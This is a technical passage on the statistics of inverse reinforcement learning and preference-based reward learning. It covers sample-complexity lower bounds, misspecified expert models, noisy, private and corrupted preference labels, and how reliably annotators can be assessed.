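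When behaviour extends over several steps, there are even more compatible rewards. If an episode has $H$ steps, Metelli and colleagues write every compatible reward as

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb E\bigl[V_{h+1}(s')\bigr]-c_h(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $V_h(s)$ is the total reward that the expert expects from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, with $V_{H+1}=0$. The penalty $c_h(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. We can choose $V$ freely. With two steps and no penalties, for example, let $V_2$ be 1 on the left and let all its other values be 0. The resulting reward pays 1 for any action taken on the left at step 2, but charges 1 at step 1 for ending up there. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so the expert's behaviour is still optimal.

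Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the zero reward is compatible with every expert, so finding one compatible reward is trivial. Like Metelli and colleagues, they therefore try to estimate the set of all compatible rewards. If the learner knows the expert's actions and the transition probabilities, the formula gives this set exactly, without any data. The statistical problem arises because the learner usually doesn't know where actions lead, including actions the expert never takes.

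### Problems built on a sphere

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a single reward that depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, which excludes trivial answers. The learner knows this policy and estimates the transitions from an observed trajectory. They assume that some reward, with absolute values summing to 1, makes any single deviation from the policy worse than following it by at least a margin $\mu$.

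In the hard instances, the expert's action leads to each of the $S$ states with probability $1/S$. The other action has slightly different probabilities, which vary between instances. In each state, the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities is a vector. A reward explains the expert only if its inner product with each of these vectors is nonnegative, and the rewards that satisfy this condition form a cone.

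To build the many non-overlapping cones they need, Komanduru and Honorio spread points over the unit sphere in $S-1$ dimensions and join neighbouring points into the faces of a solid. The rays from the centre through each face form a cone, and each cone defines one instance. The reward for that instance points through the middle of the face. A reward that strictly explains the expert in one instance fails in all the others, so finding such a reward identifies the instance. For four states, the points can be the 12 corners of an icosahedron, whose 20 faces give 20 instances.

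If the difference vectors have length $\eta$, each observed transition contributes at most $2\eta^2S/(1-S\eta)$ nats to the KL divergence between two instances. For their explicit bounds, Komanduru and Honorio use the simplest arrangement, a regular simplex with $S$ faces. Fano's inequality then shows that succeeding more than half the time requires at least order

$$\frac{\log S}{S^2\mu^2}$$

transitions. The margin in this family can be at most of order $S^{-3/2}$, and at the largest margin the bound becomes $S\log S$.

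The constants are small, so for 100 states at that margin, the theorem shows only that 47 transitions are too few. The bound exceeds one transition per state only when there are more than about 3,700 states. Using only $S$ instances also limits the order of the bound, since $\log M$ is then $\log S$. A finer arrangement of points has many more faces but narrower cones, which reduces the margin.

Komanduru and Honorio check the bound by running five existing algorithms on a problem with seven states, seven actions and a margin of about 0.0032. Their formula gives a bound of about 372 transitions for this problem. They count how often the estimated reward reproduces the expert's policy. Below or close to the bound, every algorithm succeeds less than half the time, and success rates improve only well above it. These results are consistent with the theorem, but also with a far higher true requirement.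 A second test with a different margin doesn't cover enough problem sizes to check how the requirement grows with $S$.

### The distance between two sets of rewards

Metelli and colleagues estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, so they need a loss that compares sets. They limit rewards to values between $-1$ and 1, and measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference over all states, actions and steps. To compare two sets, they find the distance from each reward in one set to the closest reward in the other, and take the largest of these distances. They then swap the sets, repeat the calculation, and take the larger of the two results, called the Hausdorff distance.

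In the two-state example, rewards depend only on the state. One set contains the rewards that are at least as high on the right as on the left, and another contains those that are at least as high on the left as on the right. The reward with $-1$ on the left and 1 on the right belongs to the first set. The closest reward to it in the second set is zero everywhere, so the distance between the sets is 1.

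A small error in the transition probabilities can change which rewards are compatible with the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert's action leads to state $X$ with probability $0.5+\eta$ and otherwise to $Y$, while the other action leads to each with probability 0.5. A state-only reward is compatible if it is at least as high in $X$ as in $Y$. If the expert's action instead leads to $X$ with probability $0.5-\eta$, the condition reverses. The distance between the two sets of compatible rewards is 1 for every $\eta>0$, but the KL divergence between the two transition distributions vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks. By the two-point argument, no finite number of samples guarantees an error below 0.5. If the reward must also satisfy a margin, like the one Komanduru and Honorio assume, a small error in the transitions can leave no reward that satisfies it, as an example from Metelli and colleagues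 shows.

When rewards may also depend on the action and the step, these jumps disappear. If the learner knows which actions the expert takes, the distance between the true and estimated reward sets is at most $2H$ times the largest total error in any action's next-state probabilities. A policy that is optimal for a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. But the learner doesn't know which member of the estimated set is close to the expert's reward, so even a perfect estimate of the set doesn't determine what to do in a new situation.

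### Two constructions for unknown transitions

The learner can now query any state, action and step, and each query returns one random next state. Metelli and colleagues first assume that the expert's policy is known. Any learner that recovers the compatible set to within $\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$, then needs at least order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right)$$

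queries in the worst case, where $A$ is the number of actions. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

The $\log(1/\delta)$ term comes from a family with order $A$ instances for each state and step. In the base instance, every action leads to $X$ or $Y$ with equal probability, and the learner stays there until the end. Another instance raises the probability of reaching $X$ to $0.5+\eta$ for one action that the expert does not take. Suppose the reward is $-1$ per step in $X$ and $1$ per step in $Y$. With $T$ steps left, the altered action loses $2\eta T$ in expected future reward, so the expert's choice can still be optimal even if the altered action's immediate reward is $2\eta T$ higher. In the base instance, both actions have the same expected future reward, so the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as the other. Any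 reward that satisfies this must differ from the first by at least $\eta T$ in one of the two immediate rewards, so the sets of rewards compatible with the two instances are at least $\eta T$ apart.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $T=10$, setting $\eta=0.02$ separates the sets by $2\varepsilon$. Each sample of the altered action contributes 0.0008 nats, so at $\delta=0.05$ the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality requires about 2,010 samples of that action on average in the base instance. The learner has to rule out such a change for every unused action in every state at every step. With ten states, five unused actions per state, and ten steps with at least ten steps remaining after each, this takes about a million samples.

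The factor of $S$ comes from a second construction. The expert's action leads to each of order $S$ next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states more likely and the other half less likely, by a small relative amount $\eta$. Metelli and colleagues choose the halves from a packing whose size grows exponentially with $S$, in which any two choices differ for a fixed fraction of the states. The compatible sets are separated by order $\eta H$, so $\eta$ must be of order $\varepsilon/H$. One sample provides only about $\eta^2/2$ nats however large $S$ is, while $\log M$ grows in proportion to $S$. Fano's inequality therefore requires order $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples of each action in each state. Over all states and actions, this gives $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, with another factor of $H$ if the transitions change from step to step.

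This extra factor arises because the compatible set contains so many rewards. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states and we sample it 1,000 times. If a fixed reward is 1 in half of these states and $-1$ in the rest, we can estimate the expected reward to within about 0.03. But another reward in the set may be 1 exactly where we overestimated the probability and $-1$ where we underestimated it. For this reward, the errors add up to about 0.25, and reducing that to 0.03 would take about 60 times as many samples.

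The two terms combine as $d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ did earlier. Metelli and colleagues show that a learner achieves the same order, up to logarithmic factors, by sampling every action equally often in every state at every step. The constant they print for the second construction is more than 100 times larger than their proof supports, and the proof requires $H\ge131$, although the main theorem assumes only $H\ge12$.

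### What it costs to learn the expert's choices

If the learner doesn't know the expert's policy but knows that it is deterministic, observing the expert's action once at each state and step is enough. The problem is harder if the expert sometimes chooses at random among equally good actions. The compatible set depends on which actions the expert ever takes, but not on how often. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that the expert takes each action it uses with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$.

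Suppose in one state the expert either always takes action $a$, or takes $b$ with probability $\pi_{\min}$ and $a$ otherwise. In the second case both actions must be optimal, so in this construction they must have equal rewards. In the first case $a$ can have reward 1 and $b$ can have $-1$, so the sets of rewards compatible with the two cases are at least 1 apart. Each observation of the state adds $\log(1/(1-\pi_{\min}))$ nats to the KL divergence between the two cases. At failure probability $\delta=0.05$, the learner needs at least about 15 observations of that state when $\pi_{\min}=0.1$, and about 1,600 when $\pi_{\min}=0.001$.

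| What the learner doesn't know | Order of the number of samples |
|---|---|
| Whether an unused action reaches one state slightly more often | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The whole next-state distribution of each unused action | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The action of a deterministic expert | $HS$ |
| All the actions of an expert who randomises | $HS\log(1/\delta)\,/\,\log\frac1{1-\pi_{\min}}$ |

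The accuracy $\varepsilon$ appears only in the two rows about transitions. When the transitions are known, as they are when a language model writes text, those rows no longer apply and the compatible set is easy to learn. But the set is still large, and more demonstrations in the same environment don't make it smaller.

### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

The previous section gave a lower bound of order $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ for learning a good policy when the reward is known. Recovering the compatible set adds the term with the extra factor of $S$. Metelli and colleagues note that a similar term appears in reward-free exploration, where a learner studies an environment before being told the reward. That learner also has to prepare for every possible reward.

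Zhao and colleagues study learners that can't query states at will. An offline learner has only recorded episodes, and an online learner has to reach a state by acting. Both try to recover the formula that turns each choice of $V$ and $c$ into a reward. Zhao and colleagues compare the true and estimated rewards for the same $V$ and $c$ by averaging the difference in expected future reward over the states that a policy visits. For any measure of distance between two rewards, recovering the formula is at least as hard as getting close in the corresponding Hausdorff distance.

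Their offline algorithm is pessimistic, like Zhu and colleagues' method for comparisons. It keeps the estimated reward at or below the true one, so a policy can't do worse under the true reward than under the estimate. If the estimate is also accurate for a near-optimal policy, a policy that does well under the estimate does well under the true reward. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the problem size and a coefficient that measures coverage. The online algorithm first explores without a reward and then applies the same method.

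Zhao and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to a small factor in both the offline and online settings, and conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. For a learner that can query any state, Metelli and colleagues' equal-sampling algorithm matches their lower bound. The two pairs of bounds use different data and different losses, so they can't be compared term by term. But the factor of $S$ has a counterpart in the offline and online bounds, which is the logarithm of the number of functions $V$ needed to cover all possibilities. This logarithm is at most of order $S$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner only has to handle a short list of candidates, it is at most the logarithm of the list's length.

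### Why an imperfect expert is more informative

An optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy model is the same as the earlier model of a noisy demonstrator with reliability $\beta$, who takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r(a))$. This is also the standard model for choosing the best of several answers, so Zhu and colleagues apply their analysis of comparisons to it and give what they describe as the first sample complexity bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

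With two actions and a reward gap $g$, a demonstration is a Bradley-Terry comparison with gap $\beta g$. If $\beta=1$ and the expert in the two-state example switches 73% of the time, the gap is 1, which rules out both the zero reward and a gap of 0.001. The next table gives the Bretagnolle-Huber lower bound for distinguishing a gap of 1 from a gap of 1.2 at $\delta=0.05$.

| Reliability $\beta$ | Better action taken when the gap is 1 | Demonstrations needed, at least |
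|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 32,300 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 437 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 240 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 911 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 59,700 |
| Perfect | 100% | No number is enough |

An expert who chooses almost at random reveals little about the difference in reward between two actions, and so does one who almost never makes a mistake. An expert is most informative about small changes in this difference when they take the better action about 92% of the time.

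Over several steps, the model says that the expert takes each action with probability $\pi_h(a|s)=\exp\bigl(\beta(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s))\bigr)$, where $Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E[V_{h+1}(s')]$ and $V_h(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb E\bigl[V_{h+1}(s')\bigr]+\frac1\beta\log\pi_h(a|s).$$

This formula replaces the unknown penalty $-c_h(s,a)$ in the formula for a perfect expert with a quantity that we can estimate from the demonstrations. The noise therefore lets us infer how bad the rejected actions were, but the rest of the ambiguity remains because $V$ is still free.

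### When the model of the expert is wrong

The expert's noise helps only if the learner models it correctly. Suppose the learner assumes a perfect expert, but the real one makes a mistake in 1% of decisions. After 100 visits to a state, the learner has seen at least one mistake there with probability 63%, and it then treats the mistaken action as optimal. If the expert takes every action occasionally, all the penalties become zero after enough demonstrations. The only compatible rewards left are those under which every policy is equally good, so the learner can no longer tell what the expert prefers.

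A learner that assumes the expert is noisier than it is will overestimate the gaps in reward between actions. If the expert always chooses the better of two actions and the learner assumes $\beta=1$, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is as large as the class of rewards allows, even if the true gap is 0.001.

A learner that assumes the wrong value of $\beta$ still infers the right sign for the gap, so it can pick the better of two demonstrated actions. But it gets the size of the gap wrong, which matters when it weighs the gap against something else. Suppose the true gap in the two-state example is 0.4 and $\beta=2$, so the expert switches 69% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta=1$ infers a gap of 0.8. If switching later carries a penalty of 0.5, the learner still switches and ends up with 0.1 less reward than if it had stayed. The demonstrations can't correct this error, because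 they depend on $\beta$ and $g$ only through the product $\beta g$.

A systematic bias can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a habit makes an expert choose the worse of two actions 60% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$, these choices have the same distribution as those of an unbiased expert for whom that action's reward is higher by 0.405. A learner that must allow for both kinds of expert therefore cannot determine which action is better from any number of demonstrations, while one that assumes the expert is unbiased becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer.

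## Flipped, private and corrupted preference labels

Biased preference labels, like a biased demonstrator, can leave a learner confident in the wrong answer. Labels can also be wrong at random, or carry noise added deliberately to protect the labelers' privacy. All of these change the distribution of the data, so they affect a lower bound through the divergence between the hard instances.

### Random flips

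Suppose answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability $p$, and a random slip then reverses each label with probability $\eta<\frac12$. The recorded probability of a win is

$$p'=(1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr),$$

so flips shrink every difference between two win probabilities by a factor of $1-2\eta$. For the KL divergence, we write the divergence between two coins as an integral:

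$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\int_q^p\frac{p-u}{u(1-u)}\,du .$$

Flips multiply both $p-u$ and $du$ by $1-2\eta$. They also move $u$ towards $\frac12$, which makes $u(1-u)$ larger. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p'\|q')\ \le\ (1-2\eta)^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q),$$

and the two sides are nearly equal when both coins are close to fair. Any lower bound that divides by the KL divergence of one comparison therefore rises by a factor of at least $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 4 for $\eta=0.25$. For the answer that wins 55% of its comparisons, the Bretagnolle-Huber requirement at $\delta=0.05$ goes from 81 labels to 324, and a majority vote needs about 1,090 instead of 270. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% for many preference datasets. If all of that noise were random flips, it would raise the requirement by a factor of at least 2.8.

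Flips increase the number of labels needed to estimate a reward gap, and the increase is larger when one answer is much better. At a gap of 5, the weaker answer wins only 0.7% of the time, and estimating the size of the gap depends on these rare upsets. A flip rate of 1% produces more false upsets than real ones, so the estimate takes about 2.5 times as many labels. Near even odds, the same flip rate requires only 4% more labels. At a flip rate of $\eta=0.25$, a gap of 5 takes about 114 times as many labels as it would without flips.

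A learner that doesn't know the flip rate $\eta$ can't determine the size of the reward gap between two answers from any number of labels, though it can still learn the gap's sign. For example, a gap of 0.4 with 25% flips gives the same label probabilities as a gap of 0.198 with none. Comparisons among more answers can help, because flips prevent even the best answer from winning with probability above $1-\eta$.

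### Privacy

Flipping labels on purpose is an old way to protect the people who give them. The usual definition of that protection is differential privacy. A randomised learner $T$ is differentially private at level $\alpha$, with slack $\tau$, if

$$\mathbb P(T(D)\in E)\ \le\ e^{\alpha}\,\mathbb P(T(D')\in E)+\tau$$

for every set of outputs $E$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger privacy, because the output then depends less on any one person's record. Cho and Sun count the prompt, both answers and the label as one record, because a prompt can contain medical details that identify its author. Much of the earlier work on private preference learning protects only the label.

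Randomised response protects the label by flipping it with probability $1/(1+e^\alpha)$ before anyone collects it. The previous calculation then applies with $1-2\eta=\tanh(\alpha/2)$. Alternatively, the learner can receive the true records, with only its output required to be private. A version of Le Cam's method for this case compares datasets instead of distributions.

We generate a dataset under each of the two rewards using a coupling that makes as many records as possible agree. For the 55% answer, we draw one uniform random number between 0 and 1 per comparison. Answer $a$ wins in the first dataset if the number is below 0.55, and in the second if it is below 0.45. Each dataset has the right distribution, but the labels differ only when the number falls between 0.45 and 0.55. In general, a record differs with probability equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions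 of one observation.

Let $N$ be the number of records that differ, and take $\tau=0$. We can turn one dataset into the other in $N$ steps, and each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\alpha$. If the learner names the wrong reward on the first dataset with probability $s$, it gives that same output, which is right for the second dataset, with only limited extra probability there. Its error on the second dataset is at least $e^{-\alpha N}(1-s)$. The two errors therefore add up to at least $e^{-\alpha N}$, and Jensen's inequality gives

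$$\text{sum of the two error probabilities}\ \ge\ \mathbb E\bigl[e^{-\alpha N}\bigr]\ \ge\ e^{-\alpha\,\mathbb E[N]} .$$

Cho and Sun use a version by Acharya and colleagues that allows $\tau>0$. It bounds the average of the two errors from below by $\frac12\bigl(0.9\,e^{-10\alpha\mathbb E[N]}-10\,\tau\,\mathbb E[N]\bigr)$, where the last term lowers the bound when $\tau>0$.

For a reward gap of $\pm\varepsilon$, $\mathbb E[N]=n\tanh(\varepsilon/2)\le n\varepsilon/2$, so a private learner needs

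$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\log\frac1{2\delta}$$

as well as the usual $\frac2{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1{4\delta}$. Privacy is the stricter requirement when $\alpha$ is below roughly $\varepsilon$. Adding noise of size about $1/\alpha$ to the vote count before announcing the winner achieves this order. The table gives the resulting lower bounds for the 55% answer at $\delta=0.05$.

| Privacy level $\alpha$ | Flip rate in randomised response | Labels, randomised response | Labels, private output |
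|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 380 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 32,500 | 232 |
| 0.01 | 49.75% | 3.2 million | 2,311 |

Randomised response adds noise to every label, whereas a private learner can add it once to the total. The second approach needs far fewer labels, but people have to trust someone with their true records.

### The private rate for a policy

Cho and Sun apply the coupling to learners that output a policy. Their hard instances have $d$ equally likely prompts, and only one has an unknown reward gap, of $+g$ or $-g$. Records about that prompt make up a share $1/d$ of the data, so $\mathbb E[N]=\frac nd\tanh(g/2)$. If $g$ is of order $d/(\alpha n)$, then $\alpha\,\mathbb E[N]$ stays constant, and every private learner has a constant chance of favouring the wrong answer at that prompt. With a KL penalty in the objective, the mistake costs order $g^2$ when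 $g$ is small and order $g$ when it is large, at one prompt in $d$. For a fixed penalty, $\alpha\le1$, $\tau\le\alpha$ and $n$ at least of order $d$, this and the non-private $d/n$ bound give a minimax loss of at least order

$$\max\left\{\frac dn,\ \min\Bigl(\frac1{n\alpha},\ \frac d{n^2\alpha^2}\Bigr)\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their own method adds noise while it learns the reward and then computes the policy from the noisy reward, which has no further privacy cost. They bound its loss by $d/n+d/(n^2\alpha^2)$, again up to logarithmic factors. By these formulas, privacy costs more than sampling noise when $n<1/\alpha^2$, and the bounds match in that range if $n$ is also at least $d/\alpha$.

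The dependence on $d$ is less settled than this suggests. Suppose each of the $d$ prompts has its own feature and its own unknown sign. We can apply the same coupling to each sign separately and add up the losses with Assouad's lemma. The privacy term in the lower bound then rises to order $d^2/(n^2\alpha^2)$, once $n$ is large enough for the rewards to stay in the class. Adding noise to each prompt's vote count achieves this order, so the privacy term dominates for these instances when $n<d/\alpha^2$. With 100 prompts and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is of order 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. Cho and Sun's upper bound is still correct because its hidden constant depends on how well the data cover the least-covered direction, and that coverage falls like $1/d$ here.

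The constants matter too. In one of their simulations, with seven features and 1,000 comparisons, the loss falls from about 0.043 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.020 at $\alpha=2$, even though both formulas imply that privacy has a negligible effect at that sample size. If the loss is the sum of a fixed term and a term proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, privacy accounts for about 70% of the loss at $\alpha=1$.

### Labels that lean one way

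Random flips leave the better answer ahead, so a large enough sample eventually identifies it. Changing labels only in favor of the worse answer can make the two answers impossible to tell apart, as in the earlier example of bad voters. When the better answer is preferred 55% of the time, changing about one label in twenty this way does more harm than flipping one in four at random.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study biased labels over $K$ episodes. In each episode the learner acts, and $M$ sources compare the result with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's result with some probability, and each source may use a different one. The differences for any one source add up to at most $\omega$ over all the episodes. Regret is the total shortfall, compared with the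 best policy, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's result. For every learner, the worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\max\Bigl\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\Bigr\},$$

up to logarithmic factors and capped at $K$.

The first term is the bandit bound with $M$ labels per try. In the hard case, all the sources are accurate, and one of $d$ actions wins with probability $\frac12+\Delta$ while the others win half the time. Each try of the better action contributes at most $4M\Delta^2$ nats, so the hardest $\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt{d/(MK)}$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{dK/M}$, which halves when the number of sources quadruples.

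The second term comes from a problem with two actions, one of which wins with probability $\frac12+\omega/K$ and the other with probability $\frac12$. Every source labels by tossing a fair coin. It deviates from the ideal judge by $\omega/K$ when the learner plays the better action and by zero otherwise, so it stays within its budget. The labels have the same distribution whichever action is better, so adding sources doesn't help. Averaged over the two cases, any learner plays the worse action half the time and has regret $\omega/2$.

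The two terms are equal when the average deviation per episode, $\omega/K$, is $1/\sqrt{KM}$. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, this deviation is half a percentage point. A source with a constant bias has $\omega$ proportional to $K$, so the guaranteed regret per episode never falls to zero.

When the rewards are linear in $d$ features and the learner knows the transitions, Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt{K/M}+d\omega$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound's dependence on $K$, $M$ and $\omega$. The algorithm gives less weight to episodes in which its estimate is uncertain, because a biased label can do the most damage there. They also claim that ordinary least squares with optimistic exploration can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$. For one source, $K=10{,}000$ and $\omega=10$, that is 1,000 instead of about 100, ignoring constants.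 They take this step of the proof from earlier work on corrupted bandits and do not construct an instance with this regret.

The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ to set the weights. If the true $\omega$ exceeds that limit, the only guarantee is the trivial bound that regret is at most $K$. A safe limit can't be inferred from the labels, because in the second construction they look exactly like uncorrupted labels for two equally good actions.

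### How reliable is an annotator?

Companies that buy labels try to find out which annotators are careful. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an annotator considers each pair properly with probability $q$ and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of $(1-q)/2$. The company checks $n$ labels to estimate $q$, but it has no answer key because careful people can disagree about which answer is better.

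One method compares the annotator's labels with an expert's. The two agree with probability $(1+cq)/2$, where $c$ is the average of $4(p-\frac12)(p_e-\frac12)$ over the pairs, $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. The other method shows the annotator the same pair twice. If a careful annotator gives different labels with probability $\kappa/2$, the two labels agree with probability $(1+cq)/2$, where $c$ is now $1-\kappa$.

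Le Cam's method applies directly, with two values of $q$ as the instances. A difference of $\Delta$ in $q$ changes the probability of agreement by $c\Delta/2$, so one check contributes about $c^2\Delta^2/2$ nats when that probability is near one half. Pinsker's inequality and the best choice of $\Delta$ give

$$\text{worst-case expected error in }q\ \gtrsim\ \frac1{4c\sqrt n},$$

which is the order that Liu and colleagues prove for both methods. With $c=0.25$ and 500 checks, the error is at least about 0.045.

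A check is much more informative on some pairs than on others. The next table shows how many checks are needed to distinguish an annotator with $q=0.8$ from one with $q=0.95$ at $\delta=0.05$, according to the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. The expert's preferences match those of careful annotators.

| Check | $c$ | Checks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split people 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 89,000 |
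| Expert, pairs that split people 75 to 25 | 0.25 | 2,200 |
| Expert, pairs that split people 95 to 5 | 0.81 | 114 |
| Same pair twice, $\kappa=0.1$ | 0.90 | 72 |

Liu and colleagues also calculate a more optimistic bound for an inspector who knows the true preference probability of every pair. On three of four real datasets, even this inspector needs between 100 and 500 checks to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset has clearer preferences and needs far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company would have to inspect a few hundred of them, and paying the experts to do the labelling instead would make as much sense.

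The number of checks also affects how well the company can use pay to encourage care. Liu and colleagues compare a company that pays according to $n$ checks with one that observes $q$ directly. Annotators dislike risk, so the company must compensate them for the chance that careful work fails the checks. With a fixed bonus for passing, annotators choose a $q$ just high enough to make failure unlikely, which leaves a loss of order $1/\sqrt{I\,n\log n}$, where $I=c^2/(1-c^2q^2)$ is the Fisher information of one check at the ideal $q$. If pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the loss is of order $1/(In)$, and no other contract has a better rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of 4 with proportional pay but only 2.3 with a bonus. More informative checks also reduce the loss. At $q=0.9$, a repeated pair with $c=0.9$ gives about as much information as 36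 expert checks with $c=0.25$.

These results assume that the company knows $c$. The checks depend only on the product $cq$, so an annotator with $q=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.1$ produces the same rate of agreement as one with $q=0.81$ who never changes their mind, and the company cannot distinguish them however many pairs it repeats.

The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated check and earns the full bonus. These labels have no random noise, but they are biased toward length and wrong whenever the longer answer is worse. A contract that rewards consistency therefore pays annotators to produce more of them.
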